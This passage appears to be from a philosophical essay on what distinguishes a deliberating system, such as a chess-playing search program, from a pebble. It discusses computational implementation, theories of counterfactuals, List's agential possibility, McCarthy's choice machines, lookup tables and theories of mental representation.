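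The three-option search compares 0.4 with 0.7 and keeps the second option, then compares 0.7 with 0.1 and keeps it again. Bishop's deletions would replace each comparison with an instruction to keep the second option. The altered program makes the same choice, but it would also make that choice if the third payoff were 0.9. Its payoffs now have no more effect than the numbers in the pebble's table, so it no longer weighs its options. If only one comparison is replaced, the program still weighs two of the options. This loss is easy to explain, unlike the loss of an experience that fades while nothing observable changes.

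Olympia is harder to dismiss. In one possible version, an arm writes "option 2" from a fixed script while floats check that the payoffs are the expected ones, and idle chess computers would take over if they were not. This machine would have chosen differently if the payoffs had been different. Yet it seems wrong to say that it compared the options on this occasion, because the arm would have written the same thing without reading any payoff. The counterfactual test should therefore apply to the parts that produce the choice as well as to the whole machine. Requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, as Chalmers suggests, would also help, since Olympia uses one mechanism for the actual run and others for the runs that did not happen.

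### The cost of the mapping

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who criticised Yudkowsky's account of "could", considers a waterfall that is said to play chess. The laws of physics take each possible starting state of the water to a different final state, so someone could label every starting state with a chess position and the final state it leads to with a good move in that position. Unlike the labels on the warming rock, these would cover many possible runs. If the water had started in a state labelled with another position, it would have ended in a state labelled with a good move for that position.

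Aaronson asks how anyone would use the waterfall to choose a chess move. They would have to translate the position on the board into a state of the water, let the water fall, measure its final state and translate that back into a move. To write that last translation, somebody must already have worked out a good move for each position. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any workable translation would solve the chess problem by itself. He conjectures that for any chess-playing algorithm that consults a waterfall, there is another that plays equally well without it, using similar time and memory. If so, the waterfall contributes nothing. The conjecture is unproven, but it is hard to see how the water could help.

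Aaronson finds the same difficulty in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Researchers often show that one problem is at least as hard as another by translating the second into the first. This proves nothing if the method of translation could solve the second problem by itself, so they allow only weaker methods. Aaronson proposes the same rule for claims about physical objects. Calling a waterfall's computation equivalent to a chess program's is informative only if a method too weak to play chess can translate between them.

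The choice of labels can hide the work of computing an answer. For example, breaking a large whole number into its prime factors is hard in general, but trivial if the number is already written as a product of primes. Similarly, someone who labels a waterfall's final states with good chess moves has to find those moves first. With a real chess computer, however, a person who knows nothing about strategy can enter the position and read the move from the screen.

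Finding a translation is different from applying it. This distinction matters because a critic might reply that a brain's activity is also very hard to translate, yet people think. It may take centuries of neuroscience to discover how a brain stores an option, but once someone has found the code, reading off an option might take little work. For the waterfall, applying the labels to each new position means solving another chess problem.

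Barta had made a related point in 2009 in the discussion of Salamon's outline. A commenter claimed that even a rock processes information, since it exchanges heat and electrons with its surroundings, and that some of that information could almost certainly be decoded into any desired pattern. Barta answered that this takes "an ever-expanding interpretation". The list of labels for the warming rock needs a new entry for every step, while the table for the alternating automaton has two lines however long it runs. Someone who describes the rock as a computer still has to give its ordinary physical description, and the labels add no information about the rock.

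Barta allowed that a rock could compute the answer to a problem that happened to have the same structure as, say, the flow of heat through the rock, but he denied that a rock is a general-purpose computer. He saw no conflict between this and his earlier argument that rocks meet Salamon's definition of an agent. A computer, he wrote, changes someone's beliefs about the answer to a computation. A person might know only that the answer lies in some range before using the computer, and have good reason to favour one number afterwards. An agent under Salamon's definition needs only internal dynamics that somebody could in principle understand as a network of counterfactuals and preferences. He thought that every pebble has these, counting its tendency towards lower energy as a kind of preference.

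The two views are consistent because Barta held computers to a stricter standard than he thought the definition set for agents. His point about growing interpretations does not exclude the pebble, since "give 1 to whatever the laws produce" stays short however long the pebble rolls. But the pebble fails his other standard, that a computer must do some of the work, because its payoffs only copy a prediction somebody has already made. If Barta had required an agent's stored payoffs to save an observer work, as a computer's output does, he could have excluded the pebble and kept the chess program.

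### Whether everything computes something

These replies all leave open the possibility that a rock computes something. Chalmers accepts that every system implements at least a trivial one-state automaton and denies only that every system implements every automaton. The claim that every physical system performs some computation is called limited pancomputationalism, and Putnam's much stronger conclusion is an unlimited version of it.

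Campbell and Yang, in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, defend the limited version. They start from the view that a system computes a function if there is a mapping under which each possible input state would reliably lead to the right output state. For the solar system, the input is the positions, velocities and masses of its bodies at one time, and the output is its state at some later time. If the planets were moved to new starting positions, they would still end up where the laws of motion imply. The solar system therefore computes the function that those laws express, and every other deterministic system likewise computes the function expressed by the laws it follows.

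Others have tried to avoid this conclusion by adding conditions. Jack Copeland requires a system to have an architecture and an algorithm, and he rejects labels made up afterwards to fit what happened. Campbell and Yang argue that every deterministic system still meets these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more recent proposal by Anderson and Piccinini, which requires each physical state to be exactly as informative about the rest of the computation as its label. The warming rock fails this condition because a temperature of 17 degrees shows that the rock is in its second A, but the label "A" does not distinguish the second from the first.

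Campbell and Yang concede that their view does not fit the everyday meaning of "compute", under which calculators compute and puddles do not. They are interested in the technical notion that a computational theory of mind needs, and they accept computational explanation as one kind of causal explanation. Critics object that this deprives the word of its explanatory value. Defenders can answer that the value lies in saying which computation a system performs. Even if a pebble rolling down a slope computes where a body of its weight and shape will come to rest, that does not make it a system that compares hollows, just as adding numbers does not make a calculator a chess player.

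## What physical facts could make an untaken alternative possible

Suppose a deterministic chess program compares two moves, a_1 and a_2, and plays a_1. Its programmer later says that a_2 would have lost the queen. Given the program's state and the laws of nature, it was never going to play a_2. But Chalmers needs counterfactual statements like this one to say what a system computes, and so does anyone who tests a program by asking how it would play if its stored payoffs were different. If nothing physical makes such statements true, the contrast between the program and the pebble has no basis.

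The programmer's statement has more than one reading. Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* discusses a person at the top of a tall building with no safety net below. A friend tells her that if she jumped, she would die. She replies that if she jumped, there would be a net, because she has no wish to die. Both seem right, because the friend holds fixed the missing net and considers what would follow from the jump, while she holds fixed her wish to live and considers what would have led her to jump. Someone who knows that the chess program is careful might likewise say that if it had played a_2, the queen would have been safe, since it would only have played a_2 in some other position. The programmer means that the position stays as it was. Gallow calls this kind of counterfactual causal, because it holds fixed whatever the supposed event does not influence.

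### A broken law or a different past

In a deterministic universe, the laws and the initial conditions together fix every later event, including the program's move. A history in which it plays a_2 must therefore break a law or start differently. Gallow presents the difficulty as a conflict between claims that all look true. Applied to the chess program, they are:

1. If the program had not played a_1, no law of nature would have been broken.
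2. If the program had not played a_1, the universe would still have started in the same way.
3. If the program had not played a_1, something that is actually true would have been false.

If no law had been broken and the universe had started in the same way, everything would have happened exactly as it did. This reasoning combines counterfactuals by the rule that if Q would have been true and R would have been true, then whatever follows from Q and R together would also have been true. Anyone who accepts the rule must give up one of the three claims. Giving up the third is hopeless, because the queen survived the actual game, so it would also have survived a_2.

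The philosopher David Lewis gave up the claim about laws. On his account, the counterfactual "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in the possible worlds most like ours where A happens. In 1979 he argued that these worlds match ours exactly until shortly before A and then diverge through a small, local violation of our laws, which he called a miracle. In the program's case, a few electrons in a memory cell might move in a way our laws forbid, so the cell holds a_2 when the program reads it. After that the laws hold again, and the opponent takes the queen.

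Gallow objects that this connects choices with physics implausibly, since it implies that if somebody had decided not to read a certain paper, our best physical theories would have been false. Lewis addressed a related worry in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981). He accepted that a person can do something such that, if she did it, a law would have been broken. But he denied that this gives her the power to break laws, because the violation would come before her act and would not be caused by it. In the chess example, the only unlawful event is the one in the memory cell, not the move a_2.

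Others keep the laws and give up the claim about the past. If the laws are deterministic, a different move now requires a different state at every earlier time, back to the beginning of the universe. David Albert and Barry Loewer have developed a version in which these differences are tiny. A vast number of exact arrangements of particles fit the same large-scale description. Roughly speaking, Albert and Loewer keep the laws and the large-scale past, including every earlier game and every history book, and let the exact state vary among the arrangements that fit. In some of these, an ordinary cosmic ray strikes the memory cell and changes a_1 to a_2. In nearly all of those, the opponent then takes the queen.

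Gallow finds this implausible too, because nobody seems to have any influence over how the universe began. A bet adapted from the philosopher Arif Ahmed makes the cost clearer. Someone is certain what the initial conditions were and must choose one of two bets:

| | Initial conditions as she believes | Initial conditions different |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

She should obviously take bet a. But if the past depends on her choice, causal decision theory recommends bet b, because it recommends the act that would bring about the best result. If she takes a, she wins $10 but must think that b would have won $11, since the past would then have been different. If she takes b, she wins $1 but must think that a would have won nothing. Bet b therefore looks better whichever she takes. A similar bet on whether a law will ever be broken raises the same problem for Lewis.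 Some philosophers reply that these are not real decisions, or that they are too strange for anyone to judge reliably.

These drawbacks matter for a general theory of choice, but they make little difference to the chess game. Lewis, Albert and Loewer disagree about how the program would have come to play a_2, but they would all agree that the move would have lost the queen, because the board and the opponent are the same on each account.

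### Setting the move and leaving the rest alone

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a method that doesn't require anyone to say how the program would have come to play a_2. A *causal model* in his sense has variables and equations, and each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of those that directly influence it. Let X be 1 if the program plays a_2 and 0 if it plays a_1. Let K be 1 if an enemy bishop attacks the square where a_2 would leave the queen. Let L be 1 if the program loses the queen. Then

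L := X × K.

In the actual game, X = 0 and K = 1, so L = 0. To find out what a_2 would have led to, we replace the equation that determines X with X = 1 and leave K unchanged. Then L = 1 × 1 = 1, which means the queen is lost.

An engineer can do something similar to the machine by overwriting the memory cell that holds the chosen move. This breaks no physical law, and she can set up the position again, force a_2 and watch the bishop take the queen. Her intervention requires a different past, in which she reaches for the keyboard, but the result still supports the equation, because the equation describes how the game responds to the move regardless of what produced it. However, the equation is itself a counterfactual claim, since it covers a value that X never took in the actual game. Pearl's method derives some counterfactuals from others, but it does not explain what makes the equations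 true.

Salamon later applied Pearl's method to her own puzzle about impossible actions and found that one must first decide which variable to set: the action, the circuitry that produces it, or the output of the abstract algorithm, which every copy of the program shares. In an ordinary chess game, all three give the same answer. But suppose the opponent predicts the program's moves by running a copy of it. Setting only the action to a_2 leaves the prediction at a_1, while setting the algorithm's output to a_2 makes the copy return a_2 as well, so the opponent will have prepared for it. Whether a_2 loses the queen may then depend on which variable one sets, even though the physical facts about the two machines are the same.

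The philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised a problem that also bears on this choice. In his example, a dam bursts and sweeps cars off a road. If there had been no cars on the road at that moment, nobody would have died. But if one removes the cars and leaves everything earlier as it was, there would also have been an inquiry into the vanished cars, which is absurd. Likewise, if one sets only the chess program's move, its records would show that it rated a_1 higher and played a_2, and the programmer would have found a fault. She does not mean this when she says what a_2 would have led to. Gallow answers Bennett's problem by proposing that variables carry presuppositions. "The program's move" might presuppose that the move came from the program's payoffs, in which case one should change the payoffs as well.

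Gallow uses causal models to keep all three claims about the laws, the past and what would have been false. On this account, a causal counterfactual is true if some correct model implies it. Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, illustrates this with two very small models. One contains the choice and a variable for whether a law is broken, with no equation between them, so changing the choice leaves the laws intact. The other contains the choice and the initial conditions, again with no equation between them, so changing the choice leaves the past unchanged. No correct model can contain all three variables, because a model's variables must be able to take every combination of values, and "a_2, no broken law, same initial conditions" is impossible. Gallow therefore rejects the rule for combining counterfactuals.

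Schwarz raises eleven objections to Gallow's account. One is that two correct models of parts of the world should fit into a larger correct model, and these two cannot. Another concerns bets. Suppose someone is confident that no law has been broken and that the universe began in a certain way. One bet pays her $1 if she is right about the laws and costs her $1 if she is wrong, and a second does the same for the initial conditions. On Gallow's account, she should accept both. A third bet pays $2 if she is right about both, nothing if she is wrong about both, and $1 otherwise. No model covers this bet, so the account doesn't determine whether she should accept it. This is a serious gap in a theory meant to guide choices, because the third bet always pays at least as much as the first two combined.

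Schwarz also gives a case where a small model seems to give the wrong answer. Someone declines to bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. If she had bet, a different hand would have flipped the coin differently, so nobody can say that she would have won. But a model with only the bet, the coin and the winnings implies that she would have. Gallow replied that the small model was never correct, because a fuller model contains a path of influence from the bet to the coin. This seems right, and it means that the truth of a counterfactual depends on which physical influences exist, whether or not a model includes them.

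### Options at a coarser level

Even if a_2 would have lost the queen, the program may not have been able to play a_2. The philosopher Christian List makes this point in *Mechanical Choices* (2022) against classical compatibilism, which takes "an agent could have acted differently" to mean "she would have, had she chosen to". List argues that this conditional can be true even if she could never have made the other choice, because it concerns the nearest worlds in which she chooses differently, and these may have a different beginning or different laws. If there were no such worlds, the conditional would be trivially true.

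In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2011) argues that untaken actions can be unconditionally possible even if determinism is true. He distinguishes physical possibility from *agential possibility*. An event is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws and the complete physical history of the world so far. An action is agentially possible if it is consistent with the history of the agent and its surroundings as our best theory of agency describes them. That theory includes beliefs, desires and circumstances but not the position of every particle, so many physical states correspond to one agential state. If some of these physical states lead to one action and some to another, both actions are possible for the agent, even though each physical state has only one successor.

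A system with four exact states, or microstates, is enough to show how this works. The laws take it from microstate 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 1. In a coarser description, microstates 1 and 2 make up the macrostate "red", and microstates 3 and 4 make up the macrostate "blue".

| Microstate now | Macrostate now | Microstate next | Macrostate next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 2 | Red |
| 2 | Red | 3 | Blue |
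| 3 | Blue | 4 | Blue |
| 4 | Blue | 1 | Red |

Every microstate has exactly one successor, so the system is deterministic. But if it starts in red, its next macrostate may be red or blue, and the coarse description doesn't determine which. This openness soon ends, because List takes into account the whole history up to the present. After two reds, the microstate must be 2, so the next macrostate must be blue. After red and then blue, the microstate must be 3, so the next macrostate must also be blue. A brain has vastly more physical states for each psychological state, so its coarse future could stay open for much longer.

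In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List argues that determinism is always relative to a level of description. This is his answer to the objection that the openness is only ignorance, since anyone who knew the microstate would know what came next. He replies that whether macrostates follow a deterministic pattern is a question about macrostates, and that bringing in the microstates changes the question. List and Marcus Pivato have also shown that a world could coherently have no lowest level, with deterministic and indeterministic levels alternating forever. In such a world, no single level would determine whether the world was "really" deterministic.

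List is right that the branching is objective, since red contains microstates with different successors whether or not anyone knows which microstate the system is in. It is less clear that this makes blue possible for a system that is actually in microstate 1. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) goes further and uses a probabilistic model, based on assumptions List is committed to, to argue that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the agential level. The four-state example shows that coarse branching can coexist with determinism, so the dispute is presumably about what else List's account requires.

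List also appeals to the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argued that "can" always means "can in view of" something, which speakers usually leave unstated. A traveller can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport, but not in view of her bank balance. In one of Kratzer's examples, a judge asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, meaning in view of only some aspects of the situation. A philosopher objects that the question makes no sense, because the murderer could not have acted otherwise in view of the whole situation. In the same way, the chess program can play a_2 in view of the rules of chess, but not in view of its code and the position.

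A pebble's future can be open at a coarse level too. Suppose a pebble rests on a sharp ridge and someone describes its position to the nearest millimetre. The pebble will roll east from some of the exact positions that fit this description and west from others. Both futures are consistent with the description, just as both red and blue are consistent with starting in red. Many accurate large-scale descriptions of physical objects leave their futures open in this way.

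The chess program does worse than the pebble here. Engineers design digital computers so that small voltage differences don't matter. A memory cell counts as holding 0 or 1 over a range of voltages, and as long as the machine works properly, the program's next step depends only on those zeros and ones. At the level of its code, the program therefore has just one possible move, a_1. The move a_2 is possible only under a description that omits some of what the program contains, such as one saying only that it is trying to win and has two legal moves. If a coarse description that allows more than one future were enough for having alternatives, the pebble on the ridge would qualify more easily than the program.

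List's reply to critics who say that agential indeterminism is merely randomness also applies to pebbles, though he does not discuss them. He associates indeterminism in statistical physics with chance. In the human sciences, he associates it with the availability of options, because those sciences distinguish what an agent could choose from what it will choose, and often explain the choice by the agent's reasons. On this view, the pebble has an open future but no options, since no good theory of pebbles needs to assume that they choose between directions. List also requires a bearer of free will to be an agent with goals, which a pebble is not.

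This test excludes the pebble because of its theory of agency, not its coarse level of description. It could also exclude the chess program. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, considers a chess computer that evaluates every legal move and picks the best. He points out that one can also describe it as going from each board position to a single next one, with no mention of choice. He thinks this description explains its behaviour equally well, so he does not count it as a choice-making agent. He treats a thermostat the same way. But he would accept a system so complex that only an explanation in terms of goals and choices was practical.

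This is an awkward result, since the chess program is supposed to be a clear case of something that considers alternatives. List concedes in a footnote that if the rule for the program's next state can't be defined without its objective function, the description may not have eliminated choice. That concession could matter a great deal, because the practical way to say which move a searching program makes from a given position is usually to describe the search and the scores. Another worry is that whether something has options shouldn't depend on which explanations people find practical. List replies that a good explanation in terms of agency can be evidence of a real capacity without being what the capacity consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. But this reply still needs an account of what the capacity consists in, which is what Barta was asking for.

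### Proofs about moves the program will not play

The proof-based reduction of "could", in which a program returns the output with the best payoff it can prove, does not require supposing a miracle or a different past. The program tries to prove statements such as "if this program returns a_2, it loses the queen". Whether such a proof exists is a matter of logic, so there is no need to imagine a world in which the program plays a_2.

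But ordinary logic counts "if P, then Q" as true whenever P is false. Since the program returns a_1, "if it returns a_2, it loses the queen" and "if it returns a_2, it wins at once" are both true. Someone with more time than the program has can run it, see that it returns a_1, and prove both sentences.

Limiting the length of the program's proofs doesn't guarantee that it finds the right sentence. Because arithmetic is consistent, the program can't prove that a move it rejects would bring an enormous payoff, but it can still prove payoffs that are too low. Suppose a variant of the program accepts the first payoff it can prove for each move, and it proves that an excellent move loses the queen. It then plays something else, which makes the sentence about the excellent move true, because its "if" part is false. Decision theorists call this the five-and-ten problem, after an agent that takes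 five dollars instead of ten because it has proved that taking the ten would be worse. The programmer would say that the agent is wrong about what would have happened, so she must mean more by "would" than logical implication.

Jessica Taylor, who has written on decision theory, takes choice as basic. On her view, an agent's idea that it can act in different ways comes before its picture of the physical world, so we don't need to find its options among the physical facts. Abram Demski, another decision theorist, replied that treating an agent as a function already assumes counterfactuals. This is a strong reply, because a function has a value for every possible input, including inputs it never receives. Describing a chess program as a function from positions to moves, for example, means saying what it would play in positions that never arise. Taking choice as basic also doesn't help with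 the pebble, because we would first have to know whether the pebble is an agent.

### Counterfactuals about a system and counterfactuals within it

Suppose that one of these accounts turned out to be completely right about what makes counterfactuals true. It would then support "if someone pushed the pebble, it would roll" just as well as "a_2 would have lost the queen". Let H be 1 if someone pushes the pebble, G be 1 if the ground beside it slopes, and R be 1 if it rolls down. A causal model for the pebble is then

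R := H × G.

This equation has the same form as the one for the queen. One can set H to 1 and test the result by pushing the pebble. Lewis could suppose that a small miracle moves the pebble, and Albert and Loewer could suppose a slightly different arrangement of particles. Barta was therefore right that the laws of physics support a great many counterfactuals about a pebble, but it doesn't follow that the pebble represents any of them.

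The programmer's statement about a_2 would be just as true if the player had chosen a_1 without comparing moves, either by reading it from a lookup table that lists a move for each position or by rolling dice. The queen would have been lost because of the bishop and the square, which are the same no matter who is playing or how they choose.

The program that compares moves also stores a payoff for a_2, which can differ from the facts of the game. If the program does not account for the bishop, it may represent a_2 as a good move even though a_2 would lose the queen.

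The moves available to a system can also differ from the moves it represents. List notes that decision theorists call the options a person actually attends to her "consideration set", which may include only some of the options available to her. List's agential possibility concerns the available options, whereas the pebble problem concerns the considered ones. A theory showing that the pebble on the ridge really could roll either way would not show that the pebble considered either direction.

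An observer still needs counterfactuals to tell whether a system uses what it stores, because the test is whether a different payoff could have led to a different move. The observer can interpret that test using Lewis's account of counterfactuals, Albert and Loewer's, or Pearl's. But all three accounts apply to pebbles and programs alike, so the observer cannot use them to identify which objects contain payoffs.

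## Deliberation as a process inside the system

If counterfactuals hold for both pebbles and programs, the difference between them may lie in how each produces its behaviour. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (2005) divides a choice into two parts. In the first, the system works out which actions are possible and what each would lead to. In the second, it decides which result is preferable and takes the action that leads to it. Both parts can be deterministic. McCarthy attributes this simple kind of free will to chess programs. His account leaves out much that people associate with the term, such as praise, blame and the awareness of having choices.

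### Two formulas for a choice

McCarthy states the theory in the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. In this language, Result(e, s) is the situation that would follow if event e occurred in situation s. The theory of Result covers what would follow from a_1 and what would follow from a_2, but it doesn't specify which of them will happen, so McCarthy describes it as having branching time. Two further formulas settle the matter:

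Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a_1, a_2, s)), s)

Choose(actor, a_1, a_2, s) = a_1 if Prefers(actor, Result(a_1, s), Result(a_2, s)), and a_2 otherwise.

The first means that in situation s, the actor does whatever Choose returns. The second means that Choose returns a_1 if the actor prefers the result of a_1 to the result of a_2, and a_2 otherwise.

His example is greedy John, who always prefers more money to less. Action A_1 would leave John with $2 million, and A_2 with $1 million. The branching theory contains both outcomes. Once we add the two formulas, it follows that John does A_1, and only one future remains. The branches are in the theory that John uses to decide, so the physical world doesn't need to branch.

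The outcomes in such a theory are incomplete states of the world, which McCarthy calls approximate situations. A chess program's predicted position, for example, records where the pieces would stand but not the voltages in the computer. This helps with Salamon's puzzle about impossible actions. The voltages rule out a_2, but the program can suppose a_2 without contradiction because its representation of the game omits them.

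The branching theory also leaves out any prediction of what the actor will do. In the discussion of Salamon's definition, a commenter explained that such a prediction would not help. If an agent takes whichever action it predicts it will take, it could take any action, because any prediction it makes will come true. Likewise, a calculator designed to show whatever it shows for 2 + 2 could show any number. McCarthy's mechanism avoids this problem because its second part compares results.

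The formulas alone do not exclude the pebble, because someone could write that it "prefers" rolling down to staying put. McCarthy excludes such cases in his prose by explaining that the criterion concerns the system's internal structure. To meet this criterion, the pebble would have to contain a process that works out the results of rolling and of staying.

Simplicity is not what disqualifies the pebble. McCarthy rejects the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that free will requires complexity, and thinks greedy John may be about as simple as a chooser can be. In an earlier paper, McCarthy (2000) credited an ordinary chess program with a little free will because it considers alternatives, and a car with none, although a car is a complicated machine.

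### Machines that choose and machines that react

Gary Drescher, an artificial intelligence theorist whose book *Good and Real* (2006) defends free choice in a deterministic universe, makes a very similar distinction between situation-action machines and choice machines. Dennett explains it in *Pulling Our Own Strings*, an interview in *Reason* magazine. A *situation-action machine* has rules of the form "in situation X, do A". Dennett compares it to someone who consults a list kept in a wallet when a decision comes up, without knowing the reason for any entry. A *choice machine* works out what would happen if it took different actions, and chooses according to how much it values each outcome. A blink reflex is like the first kind of machine. McCarthy contrasts this reflex with deciding whether to push through some bushes by weighing the advantages against the danger to one's eyes.

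Drescher's talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009) describes an agent in a deterministic virtual world. If it moves right, it will get some fruit, and if it moves left, it will fall off a cliff. The agent works out both outcomes, assigns a positive value to the fruit and a negative one to the fall, and moves right. It never moves left, partly because it has worked out what would happen if it did.

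Drescher adds that an agent that correctly anticipates outcomes will do better than one that acts at random or does nothing because the future is already fixed. This partly answers Salamon's question about why such algorithms are useful. But it doesn't show that a choice machine does better than a good situation-action machine, since an agent with the rule "at this spot, move right" would get the fruit too.

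### The same answer from a search and a table

Suppose that a program must return one of three numbers, −1, 0 or 10, and that the payoff for returning x is F(x) = 9 − (x − 2)². A searching program stores the three numbers and the formula. It computes payoffs of 0, 5 and −55, finds that 5 is the largest and returns 0. A lookup table for the same problem has one entry, 0, and returns it without computing anything. Now suppose someone changes the payoff formula to 9 − (x − 9)²:

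| Action x | Payoff under the old formula | Payoff under the new formula |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −91 |
| 0 | 5 | −72 |
| 10 | −55 | 8 |
| Searching program returns | 0 | 10 |
| Lookup table returns | 0 | 0 |

When the formula changes, the searcher's answer changes because the searcher uses the formula to compute it, while the table's answer stays the same until somebody rewrites the entry. Each program's output is a function of its state both before and after the change, but the two programs compute their outputs differently.

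A forum commenter who used the same three numbers distinguished the real payoff from the program's model of it. The real payoff of returning 10 can't be observed until the program returns 10, so the program has to rely on the model. If the real payoffs change and nobody updates the stored formula, the searcher will keep returning 0, just as the table does.

Changing the formula doesn't always distinguish a search from other methods. Suppose the payoff is 9 − (x − c)², where c is adjustable. The best action is always the one closest to c. A programmer who notices this can write a rule that returns −1 if c is below −0.5, 10 if c is above 5, and 0 in between. Apart from ties, this rule gives the same answer as the searcher for every value of c, but it never computes a payoff. Distinguishing the two requires intervening during the computation. If c is 2 and someone changes the searcher's payoff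 for 10 from −55 to 20 just before the comparison, the searcher returns 10. The same intervention can't be made on the rule because it has no payoff for 10 to change.

Some programs fall between a full search and a table. One might store the finished payoffs 0, 5 and −55 and compare them without working out the result of any option. McCarthy considered a version of his theory in which the actor ranks actions directly, but he was doubtful because he couldn't see how to represent ordinary preferences between actions except as preferences between their results.

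Another program might stop at the first action that is good enough, which McCarthy mentions as a possible design for chess. If it takes the three numbers in order and accepts any payoff above 4, it computes a payoff of 0 for the first and 5 for the second, then stops. It returns the second number, 0, as the full search does, but it has considered only two of the three actions.

### Search that took place earlier

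The usual program for tic-tac-toe considers its moves. But the game has so few positions that a programmer could instead store a move for each one. McCarthy held that the second program would lack free will in his sense, even if it played exactly like the first. He also cited Ken Thompson's chess programs, which play endgames with five or fewer pieces from tables, without looking ahead. McCarthy concluded that whether a system chooses depends on its structure and not just on its behaviour. He conjectured that any successful program for the full game of chess must look ahead, but neural networks that play well without searching have since put this in doubt.

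Building Thompson's tables did require a search. His method, retrograde analysis, works backwards from finished positions to the positions that can lead to them. Barta made the point more generally in his exchange about the pebble. He imagined a chess program that picks its move directly from the arrangement of the board, using rules about where the bishop stands and how many pawns are in the way. For the program to play well, some other process must have explored the game, found regularities in it and expressed them compactly. The program would therefore implicitly contain the results of earlier simulations.

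Barta suggested that humans are mostly like this. Many ways of behaving arose during evolution, and people have inherited a compressed record of what worked in the form of heuristics. He asked whether a machine that operated only this way would count as a could/would/should algorithm.

A chess program that reads its endgame moves from a precomputed table shouldn't count as considering alternatives, even though the retrograde analysis that produced the table examined them. Similarly, someone who reads a logarithm from a printed table isn't calculating it, although a mathematician once did. The difference would show if stalemate became a win. A searching program given the new rule would change its play at once, whereas the table-reading program would play by the old rule until someone recomputed the table.

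Evolution also differs from retrograde analysis, which represented losing moves without anybody having to play them. Natural selection represents nothing in advance. Animals with harmful tendencies acted on them and left fewer offspring. If selection alone produced a human reflex, then nothing considered the alternatives at any stage of its evolution.

Barta may well be right about how people usually act. McCarthy agreed that much human behaviour is a direct reaction to the situation, and noted that people often practise an action so that they can stop comparing consequences. This is compatible with McCarthy's criterion because the criterion applies to particular actions. The same person can compare what is in the fridge to choose a dessert, then catch a falling glass without considering alternatives.

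Another commenter pointed out that people often invent explanations of their own reasoning. They may wrongly believe that they weigh options and then write programs that match this false picture. That could be true of people, but a program that computes three payoffs and compares them still performs those steps, even if its author's mind works differently.

Nesov doubted that there was an important difference between an agent and a lookup table. He wrote that an agent is a highly compressed representation of something equivalent to a table, since the two give the same output for every input. If a program compares twenty moves and each payoff can take ten values, a table of its choices needs 10^20 rows, while the program needs only twenty numbers and nineteen comparisons. But a compressed table doesn't always search through alternatives. The rule with cut-offs at −0.5 and 5 compresses a table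 that would have a row for every value of c, and it doesn't consider any payoffs. Nesov's description is accurate about what an agent computes, but it omits the steps of the computation.

The forum's example of a person who has just died shows that having the right structure isn't enough either. Nesov observed that she still makes choices in some hypothetical situations, such as those in which she recovers, and that a tree also makes choices in some, though far fewer. He asked where to draw the line. We don't need such a line to tell whether a comparison is running now. How much it would take to start one is a matter of degree, ranging from very little for a sleeping person or a paused chess program to a great deal for a tree.

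### What makes an inner state stand for an option

All this assumes that the −55 in the searcher's memory stands for the payoff of returning 10. Physically, the −55 is a pattern of voltages, and a theory of deliberation has to explain what connects that pattern to an action the program doesn't take.

Theories of representation rely mainly on three conditions. Informational theories require a state to carry information about what it represents by varying with it. Functional theories require later stages of the system to use the state to produce behaviour. Other theories add that the state must be capable of error, and many of them explain error by the purpose the state gained through design, learning or natural selection. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses all three as criteria.

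*Use and usability* (2026) describes covariation alone as the least restrictive concept of representation. Under this concept, a person's heart rate represents how excited or anxious they are, whether or not their heart rate affects anything they do. The pebble meets this condition because its temperature varies with the sunshine.

For options, however, covariation can also be too strict. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) measures representation as the information that a system's internal states share with its environment, given what its sensors register. In symbols,

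R = I(E; M | S),

where E is the state of the environment, M is the internal state, S is the state of the sensors and I is the amount of shared information. Information about imagined worlds doesn't count towards R. This is a sensible way to measure how well a network keeps track of its surroundings. But an action that a system considers and rejects happens only in an imagined world. If the searcher never returns 10, nothing in its memory can vary with its doing so.

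Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, suggests a connection between a representation and an action that doesn't require the action to occur. In his model, the part of a robot that makes decisions has a label for each command the robot can send to its motors. A label represents a command because choosing the label triggers that command. Similarly, the searcher's entry "10" stands for returning 10, even if the entry never wins, because the program would return 10 if that entry had the highest payoff. The pebble has no part that would make the pebble jump if a process inside it selected that part.

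Untaken options therefore don't need a special format. A forum commenter pointed out that a computer can store "the president is Obama" and "the president is McCain" in the same form, although only one was true. The searcher likewise stores the payoff of the action it takes in the same way as the payoffs of the actions it doesn't take.

The requirement that a system use its informative states may not exclude the pebble, though it seems to. A pebble's flatness carries information about how long water has worn it down. The same flatness affects how the pebble moves, since a flat pebble slides where a round one rolls.

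The possibility of error distinguishes the pebble from the searcher. If a rockfall had flattened the pebble in a second, its shape would mislead a geologist, but the pebble would not slide incorrectly. If the searcher's formula gives −55 for returning 10 when that action would have yielded 8, the number is wrong and the program does worse for relying on it. Whether the number is wrong depends on what returning 10 would have led to, a counterfactual of the kind Lewis and Pearl tried to explain.

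An entry in a lookup table can also be wrong by giving a bad action. But the table with the single entry 0 has no part that could be wrong about the payoff of 10, because it contains an instruction for one action and no representation of the others.

It is less clear why the searcher's number should be judged against the real payoff at all. One could appeal to the programmer's intentions if the searcher is a program, or to natural selection or learning if it is an animal. But an exact copy of the searcher that formed by chance would compute and compare the same numbers, even though it had no programmer and no history. Theories that rely on origins imply that the copy represents nothing, which is hard to accept if the question is whether it weighs options.

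An observer should not expect to find a separate part of the system for each option. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that the carriers of a representation in a neural network are generally not individual neurons or even sets of neurons. They can be quite abstract, such as regions in the space of all the network's possible states. Options represented this way are harder to find, but they are still physical.

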